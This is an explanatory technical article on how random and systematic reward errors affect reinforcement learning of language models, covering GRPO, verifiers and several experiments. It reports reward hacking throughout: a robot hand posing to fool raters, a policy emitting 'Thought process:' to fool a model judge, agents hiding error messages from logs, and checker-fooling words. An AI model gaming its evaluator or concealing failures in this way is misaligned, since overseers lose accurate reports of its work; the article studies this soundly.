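# Random Reward Noise and Errors That Follow an Evaluator's Blind Spots

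## How a mistaken reward reaches the trained model

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The system being trained, called the policy, produces outputs such as answers to questions, computer code or robot movements. An evaluator gives each output a number, called the reward. The evaluator may be a person, a model that predicts what people would prefer, a language model acting as judge, or a short program that compares an answer with an answer key. All of these evaluators make mistakes, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish a mistaken score from a correct one.

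In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from human judgements alone. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, and they rewarded the pose. Carelessness had little to do with the error, because a more attentive rater would have had hardly any more information from the same picture. Raters could make the same mistake every time the hand took up that position. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

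### One round of training

Training repeats a short cycle. The policy receives a task and produces several outputs, with enough randomness that they differ. The evaluator scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly, making outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The next round begins with the adjusted policy.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that most openly published reasoning models now rely on, shows the adjustment in its plainest form. The policy answers the same question G times (64 times in the original work), and each answer receives an "advantage":

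$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, m is the average reward of the G answers, and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The advantage is the number of standard deviations by which a reward lies above or below the group's average. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it, while a separate penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference model. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so it usually uses far more samples per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

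Suppose the policy gives eight answers, two of them right, and a checker that makes no errors gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The two right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. If the checker instead accepts one wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises to +1.29, the same as that of the two right answers, which drops from +1.73. If the checker rejects one of the two right answers, that answer's advantage falls to −0.38, so the policy becomes less likely to give it again, while the other right answer's advantage rises to +2.65. If the checker accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that round.

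The formula doesn't include whether an answer is actually correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including wrong answers. The basic version of GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage. If an answer is rewarded because of a phrase in its first line, the phrase, the reasoning after it and the final number all become more likely.

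### Where the score comes from

Two families of methods differ in who or what supplies the reward. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the robot hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which three processes ran side by side. The policy acted and learned from predicted rewards. A human compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The third process continually refitted a reward model, a network that predicts the human's verdict, to the choices collected so far. Much as with chess ratings, the larger the gap in predicted reward between two clips, the higher the probability that the human prefers the better-rated one.

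The reward model saves labour. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. On a set of simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Errors can therefore enter when the human misjudges a clip or when the reward model misjudges clips unlike any the human has seen. The second problem appeared when the researchers stopped collecting comparisons early in training. DeepMind (2017) reported that the reward model then overestimated rewards in unfamiliar situations, and one agent learned to hit the ball back and forth rather than win or lose the point. Further comparisons help by correcting the reward model's mistakes. The robot hand is an example of the first problem, since a reward model that copied the raters' judgement perfectly would have copied their mistake too.

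The newer family is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training language models. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic test that gives a fixed reward (10 points in *Tulu 3*) for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* used roughly 30,000 prompts. For math problems, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it exactly matched the key. For prompts that constrain the form of the output, a function written for each type of constraint checked whether the output satisfied it. Other verifiers run the policy's code against unit tests or use a language model to compare the output with a reference answer.

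According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers are cheap and need no human raters, and researchers have widely assumed that they are hard to game. A fixed program avoids the guesswork in a reward model's scores for unfamiliar outputs, but it may test for something other than what its author wanted. When the verifier is itself a language model, its scores for unfamiliar outputs also involve guesswork.

### Kinds of error

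A reward is mistaken when it differs from the true reward, which is the one the designer would give with full knowledge of the output and its effects. A false positive rewards a wrong output, and a false negative withholds reward from a right one. The rates of these two errors together determine how much signal a noisy verifier keeps, a quantity known as Youden's J. The true reward depends on what the designer decides to value. A correct number reached through faulty steps deserves its reward if the designer cares only about final answers, but rewarding it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

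The more important division is by what the errors depend on. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random when, once the true reward is fixed, it is independent of the task and the output. Even someone who knew everything about a wrong answer could not predict whether the evaluator would accept it. A systematic error depends on some property of the task or the output, so it recurs whenever that property does.

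An overall error rate does not show whether errors are random or systematic. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four answer checkers for mathematics and found that one of them accepted 16% of answers that were off by exactly one. The checker accepted none of these answers when the correct value was below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 up, because it tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. A checker that accepted a random 16% of these answers would have had the same overall error rate. During training, however, random error rates stay constant, while systematic ones can rise or fall as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the error.

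A systematic error is exploitable if it favours the policy and the policy can trigger it often enough to be reinforced for it. Either condition can fail. On arithmetic problems, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any output containing the word "python". One small instruction-tuned model never produced the word during training, and it learned about as well as it did with a faultless checker. Two other models learned to exploit the flaw. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on both the evaluator and the policy, so an audit of the evaluator alone can miss it. Some properties are also hard for a policy to produce. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain length range, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% for most of the ranges tried.

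A blind spot is a set of differences between outputs that matter to the true reward but that the evaluator cannot detect. For example, the robot's raters could not tell holding an object from hovering in front of it until the white lines were added. Only some systematic errors are exploitable, and only some exploitable errors lie in a blind spot, since an evaluator can also misjudge differences it is able to detect. A policy cannot exploit a blind spot that its outputs never reach.

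Four concrete errors show where the lines fall.

| Error | Kind | Direction | Exploitable? | In a blind spot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's mouse slips | Random | Either | No | No |
| A checker rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" | Systematic | False negative | No | No |
| A model judge accepts a stock phrase with no answer after it | Systematic | False positive | Yes, if the policy produces the phrase | No |
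| A rater never opens the log file | Systematic | Mostly false positive | Yes, if the policy can leave its failures there | Yes |

The slip of the mouse is random because it has nothing to do with what is in the clips. A rater who tends to hit the left-hand button also errs at random in this sense, if the software shuffles which clip appears on the left. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this kind of error in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, however obvious the right choice. They dealt with a blind spot by changing the tasks instead. The standard scoring for their robot tasks penalised large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but raters could not see these on video, so the researchers removed the penalty.

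The checker's error with "0.5" is entirely regular, but it lowers the policy's reward. Such errors are common. One checker in Xin's audit rejected 25.4% of equivalent rewritings of fractions and decimals, and two configurations of another rejected "1/2" when a full stop followed it. The policy can gain only by avoiding the rejected form. When Egashira and colleagues had a checker reject every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. This kind of error is nearly the reverse of a blind spot, because the checker reacts to a difference that does not matter.

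Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the stock phrase when a training run failed. The policy had shrunk its answers to openers such as "Thought process:", and the model judge kept rewarding them. In a later test on questions from many subjects, the judge from that run accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, against 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. This error is not classed as a blind spot here because the judge had all the information it needed, including the reference answer. The distinction is not very sharp, since one could say that a judge which reliably misses an empty answer "cannot" detect it. A workable test is whether a better evaluator with the same information would have caught the fault, and in this case other judges mostly did.

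Suppose an agent reports that it has installed a program, and the only trace of a failed installation is an error message in the log file. If the rater never opens the log, the score cannot depend on whether the program works, because the report looks the same either way. The effect on training is the same whether the rater lacked access to the log or ignored it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar case, in which the human reads the log but the agent can keep error messages out of it. A human who trusts the log then gives a higher score when the error is hidden than when it appears, so training can favour hiding it. This is an instance of what the paper calls deceptive inflation.

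The claim to be tested is that random reward errors mostly cancel over training. Errors that come from what the evaluator cannot check do not cancel, and they favour outputs that look correct over outputs that are correct.

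## Why random errors mostly cancel, and when they do not

A policy can still learn from a checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. If the checker gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for each it rejects, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers earn 0.2. Training adds up small adjustments from many thousands of outputs, so the gap between these averages outweighs the individual mistakes.

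### The expected reward

Let f be the checker's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate, both fixed. Let r* be the true reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer receives a reward of 1 with probability f, and a right answer receives it with probability 1 − n. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (1 - f - n)\,r^* = f + J\,r^*$$

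The factor J is Youden's J. In the example it is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If a share p of the policy's answers to a question is right, the average reward is f + Jp. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which removes f when the group is large. A right answer is then J(1 − p) above the average and a wrong one is Jp below it. With a perfect checker these distances would be 1 − p and p, so noise shrinks both by the factor J but reverses neither. If a quarter of the answers are right, the example checker leaves right answers 0.45 above the average instead of 0.75, and wrong ones 0.15 below it instead of 0.25.

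Random errors cancel over many comparisons, not within a single one. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the example checker ranks them correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, reverses them with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and gives both the same reward with probability 0.32. Correct rankings exceed reversed ones by 0.60, which again equals J. A random error does not depend on what a wrong answer contains, so the mistaken rewards favour no particular phrase or method, and the policy has no way to get more of them.

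GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise therefore multiplies the learning signal by J times the ratio of the clean to the noisy standard deviation. When the policy gets half its answers right, the example checker gives the same standard deviation as a faultless one, so the signal keeps 60% of its strength. When the policy gets only 2% right, the signal keeps about 21%. Noise weakens the signal most on questions that the policy seldom solves and, by symmetry, on those it seldom fails.

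When J = 0, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the expected push towards right answers is zero. This happens when both error rates are 50%, or when the checker accepts a random 30% of all answers. When J is negative, training favours wrong answers. For example, a checker with a 60% false positive rate and a 50% false negative rate gives wrong answers an average reward of 0.6 and right answers 0.5.

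Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this arithmetic into an equation for how the share of right answers changes during training with GRPO. In its simplest form, with η as the learning rate and σ as the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, it reads:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, p rises towards 1 whatever the noise level, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. The paper's title refers to this result, that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a checker that has J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a faultless one. At p = 0 the equation gives no change, so a question that the policy never solves stays unsolved even with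 a perfect checker.

The result depends on four idealised conditions: updates are small, error rates are the same for every output, training has no time limit, and no penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Several of the exceptions below come from dropping one of these conditions.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 problems with eight attempts per problem in each round, and scored it on 594 others. They used a full test suite to determine the true reward, then flipped it at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the problems on the first attempt.

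| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results follow the order of J, and lowering J from 0 to −0.1 eliminated nearly all of the model's ability. These results support the predicted direction of learning, but they don't establish the claim about the endpoint, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped.

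The two settings with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, with false positives doing more harm. The division by σ may explain this. For a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, a checker that errs only by rejecting correct answers accepts about 4% of attempts, while one that errs only by accepting wrong answers accepts about 74%. Rewards vary more in the second case, so σ is larger and the update is smaller. The equation predicts that false negatives will do more harm late in training, when nearly every attempt is correct, but these runs did not get close to that stage.

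Much higher noise did surprisingly little damage in an experiment on mathematics. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and flipped the rewards for some of them, so that every right answer to those problems earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without noise. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were flipped.

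A 40% flip rate gives J = 0.2, so the theory predicts that the model will still learn, but considerably more slowly. The model did learn, but it improved quickly. Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does some good. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using 40 stock phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model began to repeat its reasoning until it ran out of space. The model could therefore achieve most of the improvement on this benchmark without any information about correctness, which makes the benchmark a lenient test of tolerance to noise.

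Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and used another 90 for validation. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, with a small deduction for badly formatted answers. When they flipped the results of whole groups of attempts, average late performance stayed within one percentage point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially from 40% upwards. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at the lower flip rates. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

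In GRPO, flipping a whole group replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group but leaves the sizes unchanged. If each group is flipped with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times its value without flips. When q is 20%, on average four groups in five push the policy in the right direction at full strength, and the fifth pushes it the opposite way.

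Egashira and colleagues also found that random noise mostly delayed learning, this time on arithmetic problems with 20% false positives or 50% false negatives.

### Where random noise lowers accuracy

J alone does not predict some of the failures in these experiments. Lv and colleagues repeated their test with Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size as their main model but weaker at mathematical reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at 30% flips, even though J was 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen-2.5-7B had nearly matched its clean result. They attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. Whatever the cause, J describes the average update, while an actual run consists of a limited number of noisy updates, during which a model can lose abilities that a slightly positive average never restores.

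The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect every output for a question or only individual outputs. Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they thought flipping individual outputs would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found that individual flips did more harm. At a 10% flip rate, whole-group flips lowered Qwen3 8B's best validation score by 0.9 points, while flipping all the test results of individual attempts lowered it by 3.6 and flipping single test results independently lowered it by 4.6. GLM4 9B lost 3.0 to 3.9 points under the two kinds of individual flips and at most 1.4 under the two kinds of group flips. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes are rough.

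All these kinds of noise produce the same expected reward, but their effects differ because outputs are compared within a group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. A whole-group flip turns eight ones into eight zeros, so the rewards remain equal and the policy does not change. If the noise instead flips the reward for one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, although all eight are equally good. At a 10% flip rate, about 57% of all-right groups contain at least one such flip. These pushes have no consistent direction, but they disturb the policy, and they become more common as the policy improves and more of its groups are entirely right.

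When the number of training steps is fixed, errors that slow learning also lower final accuracy, even if a longer run would have caught up. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, 1,410 steps with J = 0.3 produced less than half the improvement that the same number of steps produced with a faultless checker.

Longer training does not make up for reward noise when a penalty ties the policy to a reference model. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Noise weakens the reward's push away from the reference model but not the penalty's pull back toward it, so the policy settles closer to the reference model.

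In a simplified case where training maximises the expected reward minus the penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.25. A faultless checker (J = 1) multiplies the odds by about 55, which raises accuracy to 93%. A checker with J = 0.6 multiplies them by about 11, which raises accuracy to only 73%. In this simplified case, lowering β in proportion to J would bring accuracy back to 93%.

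El Mansouri and colleagues prove that in GRPO with a fixed KL penalty, noise strictly lowers the endpoint, although the policy still ends up better than the reference model. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their equation. The claim that noise affects only the rate holds for training without the penalty.

The measured drop in scores varies widely. El Mansouri and colleagues mostly used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.33% with clean rewards, 69.40% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and 48.38% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.69% to 34.98% at the highest noise level. On harder problems, with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.24% to 24.87%, while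 Llama-3.2-3B only fell from 52.76% to 52.56%.

In this setting, the noise barely affected a Llama model but halved a Qwen model's accuracy, the opposite of what Lv and colleagues saw. Part of the damage may come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs combined a fixed number of passes through the data with a KL penalty, and left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change an output's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Tolerance to random errors depends on the model and the training recipe as well as on J, and these experiments don't establish a single safe error rate.

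### The dispute over random rewards

The analysis predicts no systematic improvement at J = 0. However, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that some models improve when rewards are entirely random. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

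One explanation is that clipping, which limits each update, may affect likely and unlikely outputs differently, so that even uninformative rewards leave a net push towards the model's existing habits. One of Qwen2.5-Math's habits is reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model, and that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a learning signal.

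*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, which is how widely the policy spreads probability over different outputs. A drop in entropy could help a model that already gives good answers high probability, because it would then produce those answers more often. The researchers believe that their training data does not overlap with the data used to build Qwen2.5-Math, so they do not regard it as contaminated.

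*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a more recent account, which focuses on the prompt. Researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless token sequences, either alone or with an instruction to solve the math problem. Results differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce. How much a model changes also depends on its state before training.

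These explanations are partly compatible, and the experiments behind them used different prompts, models and clipping, so the dispute remains open. None of the explanations implies that random rewards carry information about which answers are right. The findings weaken the evidence from experiments on noise tolerance, because a model that improves on random rewards will appear to tolerate almost any noise. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. This objection applies less to the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues than to most, because it included a run with purely random rewards in which the model gained only 0.6 points.

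### Random noise in the labels of a reward model

So far, every error has been drawn independently, so the checker may accept a wrong answer once and reject the same answer the next time. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise whenever a problem came up again, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. In RLHF, the random error is drawn only once, when a person labels a comparison, and the reward model learns from that label.

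Suppose that raters click the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, entirely at random. If thousands of comparisons bear on some property of the answers, such as politeness, the errors average out, much as they do in ordinary supervised learning. Errors are less likely to cancel for rare properties. Suppose only three comparisons in the data set involve an answer that ends with a proverb, and the proverb makes the answer worse each time. There is a 2.8% chance that raters mislabel at least two of the three. If the data contain a thousand equally rare properties, most of the labels will be wrong for about 28 of them.

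A reward model does not simply count votes for each property, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But a reward model with fixed weights gives the same answer the same score every time, so it repeats any mistake it has learned. If it overrates proverbs, every answer with a proverb gets a bonus, GRPO raises the probability of such answers, and more answers get the bonus in the next round. The rater's random error has become a systematic error for the policy. More rounds against the same reward model reinforce it, whereas more rounds would have averaged it out if each score had a new random error.

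Training also tends to favour outputs whose errors raise their scores. Among many outputs of similar quality, the reward model has probably overrated the one it scores highest. Training repeats this selection thousands of times, so overrated outputs become more common and underrated ones rarer. Errors that averaged zero over the original outputs therefore no longer average zero over the policy's new outputs.

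Average error rates do not show this difference. El Mansouri and colleagues treated the errors of two existing reward models for mathematics as random and estimated their rates. One had 21.6% false positives and 32.4% false negatives, giving J = 0.46. The other had 2.0% and 39.2%, giving J = 0.59. If J were all that mattered, training with the second should have worked better. Without any correction, however, Llama-3.2-1B reached 63.98% when trained with the first and only 52.52% with the second, and Qwen3-0.6B also did better with the first. The estimates came partly from correct answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, so the rates on the policies' own mistakes may have been different, which is another reason to distrust a single rate. Still, a correction based on the estimated rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points, so treating errors as random has some practical use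 even where the assumption does not strictly hold.

A policy does not always exploit a fixed error quickly. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 200 steps on open-ended questions, using reward models that agreed with human labels 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. They used GPT-4o instead of their best reward model to compare the resulting policies on 200 questions, because the policies might have learned to exploit that reward model's preferences. The policy trained with the 85% model had a win rate 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate against the policy trained with the 75% model, and 25 points higher against the one trained with the 65% model. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that bunched around the middle, so weak signals as well as wrong ones may have contributed to its policy's poor result.

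### Heavy-tailed error

How much the policy can gain from a fixed error depends on how large the largest errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out an early mathematical treatment of this. They write the learned reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X:

$$U = V + X$$

The error is a property of the output, so the policy can learn to produce outputs where X is large. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for producing outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. Whether this works depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

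A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that, among the reference model's outputs, a share 1/x² has an error above x. One output in a million then has an error above 1,000. If the policy produces such outputs 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Larger errors allow the same gain with less divergence. If the policy produces outputs with errors above a million just once in 100,000 attempts, it gains as much at a divergence of about 0.00015. The policy's average reward can therefore rise without limit while the policy stays almost indistinguishable from the reference model. Since it behaves like the reference model nearly all the time, its true value need not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's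 law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When errors have a light tail, the policy can no longer raise its average reward a lot while diverging only a little. If the share of outputs with an error above x falls as e^(−x), producing outputs with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases again raises the average reward by about 10, but the divergence is now also about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty lets the true value grow without bound, so the policy's high rewards come partly from better outputs.

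To find out which case applied in practice, they tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with unusually high rewards, but found none that offered the large gain for little divergence that the theorem describes. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have meant a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

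The theorem about heavy tails applies to reward models with unbounded scores. A checker that awards only 0 or 1 cannot produce an enormous error, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent the catastrophic case. But a bounded reward can still be wrong in the same way every time. Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome either, because the reassuring theorem holds only if the error is also independent of the true value, and the researchers say this condition seems to fail in practice.

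## What happens when the error depends on the output

Random errors cancel because every wrong answer has the same chance of a mistaken reward. When some wrong answers have a better chance than others, the policy can learn to give those. Let b(y) be the average error in the reward for an output y:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] = r^*(y) + b(y)$$

When errors are random, the average error in the reward, b, is the same for every wrong answer (f, the false positive rate) and the same for every right one (−n, where n is the false negative rate). If b also varies with wording, format or length, equally good outputs receive different average rewards.

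The average reward of a policy π, R(π), is the sum of its average true value V(π) and its average bias B(π). Training raises the sum, and the algorithm has no information about which part is rising. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. A wrong answer with the phrase gets the same advantage as a right one. A random error would probably reward a different sort of wrong answer in the next round, but this checker rewards the phrase again, and by then more of the answers contain it.

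### How much true value training can lose

If the bias is small for every possible policy, the damage is limited. Suppose B(π) always lies between −e and e. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average reward and π* the one with the highest true value. Then:

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge R(\hat\pi) - e \ge R(\pi^*) - e \ge V(\pi^*) - 2e$$

The outer steps use the limit on the bias, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher reward than π̂. Even perfect optimisation of the flawed reward therefore loses at most 2e in true value. The loss can come close to that limit. If e is 0.1, the evaluator might score the best policy, worth 0.80, at 0.70 and a policy worth 0.61 at 0.71, so optimisation would choose the second policy and lose 0.19.

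*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a version for tasks with several steps. The true improvement from one policy to another is at least the measured improvement minus 2H times the largest error in a single step's reward, where H is the number of steps. For an agent that takes 50 steps, an error of up to 0.01 per step could account for one point of measured improvement.

Both guarantees need a limit on the error that holds for every possible policy. If a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1 and accepts one particular wrong answer to each question, e is 1 and the guarantee is empty, because one possible policy gives only those answers. An audit usually measures the average error on the current policy's outputs instead. If one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that fools the checker, the phrase adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the measured error rate. The audit can't rule out a later policy that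 uses the phrase every time, which could be wrong on every question and still get full reward.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) presented an early theory of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. They considered assuming that the two rewards differ only slightly, but all their examples violated this. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon and hit the same targets for points while losing every race.

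Limiting the number of corrupt states does not help in the worst case. With as few as two corrupt states, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the reward it could earn. If 100 states are at risk of corruption, it can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This holds even when at least half of these states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. An agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

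These agents can explore every state and remain in whichever they prefer. A language model learns only from the outputs it samples, so it may never come across the corrupt ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified type of policy. If the reward is wrong only for outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on the flawed reward gives nearly the same policy as training on the true one. The highest initial probability these outputs can have shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee eventually stops covering any particular rare error.

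### How wrong answers displace right ones

A checker gives a right answer and an accepted wrong answer the same reward, so it isn't obvious why training would ever move from one to the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does, for a checker that makes no false negatives. Let p be the share of outputs that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of right answers is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

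$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss of right answers as accepted outputs shift towards wrong ones. The right side is the gain from the checker accepting more outputs overall. The average reward is p, which never falls in the idealised version of training, so reward can rise while accuracy drops.

In the simplest case there is one right answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer, and the policy can adjust the weight of each separately. The formulas of Moya and colleagues then imply that q grows whenever it is above one half, so the more common of the two accepted answers becomes more common relative to the other. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 10% of the time and the accepted wrong one 30% of the time. Both become more common at first, while the rejected answer becomes rarer. If the figures are 10% and 80%, the right answer becomes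 rarer even though it earns full reward every time, because the policy gives it less often than the accepted wrong answer and training therefore reinforces it less.

In real models, an update changes the probabilities of many answers at once. An update that makes right answers more likely can also further raise the probability of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. Leakage can also favour right answers. Updates carry over between questions too. A phrase that fools the checker may work on every question at once, whereas learning to solve the questions takes longer.

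Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with access only to the outputs, the checker's verdicts and the model's parameters cannot detect wrong answers that the checker has accepted. If the checker gives the same verdicts in a run where every accepted answer is right and a run where some are wrong, training makes the same updates and leaves the same record in both. Everitt and colleagues describe a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. Without further information, the robot cannot determine whether the water has short-circuited its sensor or its designer wants it to stand there.

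### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

To see these effects in practice, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the right answer, they could track true accuracy alongside the reward. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model answered 64 new questions four times each.

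Some checkers made random errors. Others rejected right answers depending on whether the answers contained the typesetting code for a displayed formula. A third group accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right value, and a fourth accepted any output that contained a chosen word. After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new questions.

| Checker used in training | Correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Correct answers, OLMo3-7B |
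|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Faultless | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
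| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker makes practically no errors. It is delayed if accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up at a similar level. It plateaus if accuracy rises but stops well short of that level, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls, often to near zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo3-7B finished up to 13.5 points behind the ideal run. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses.

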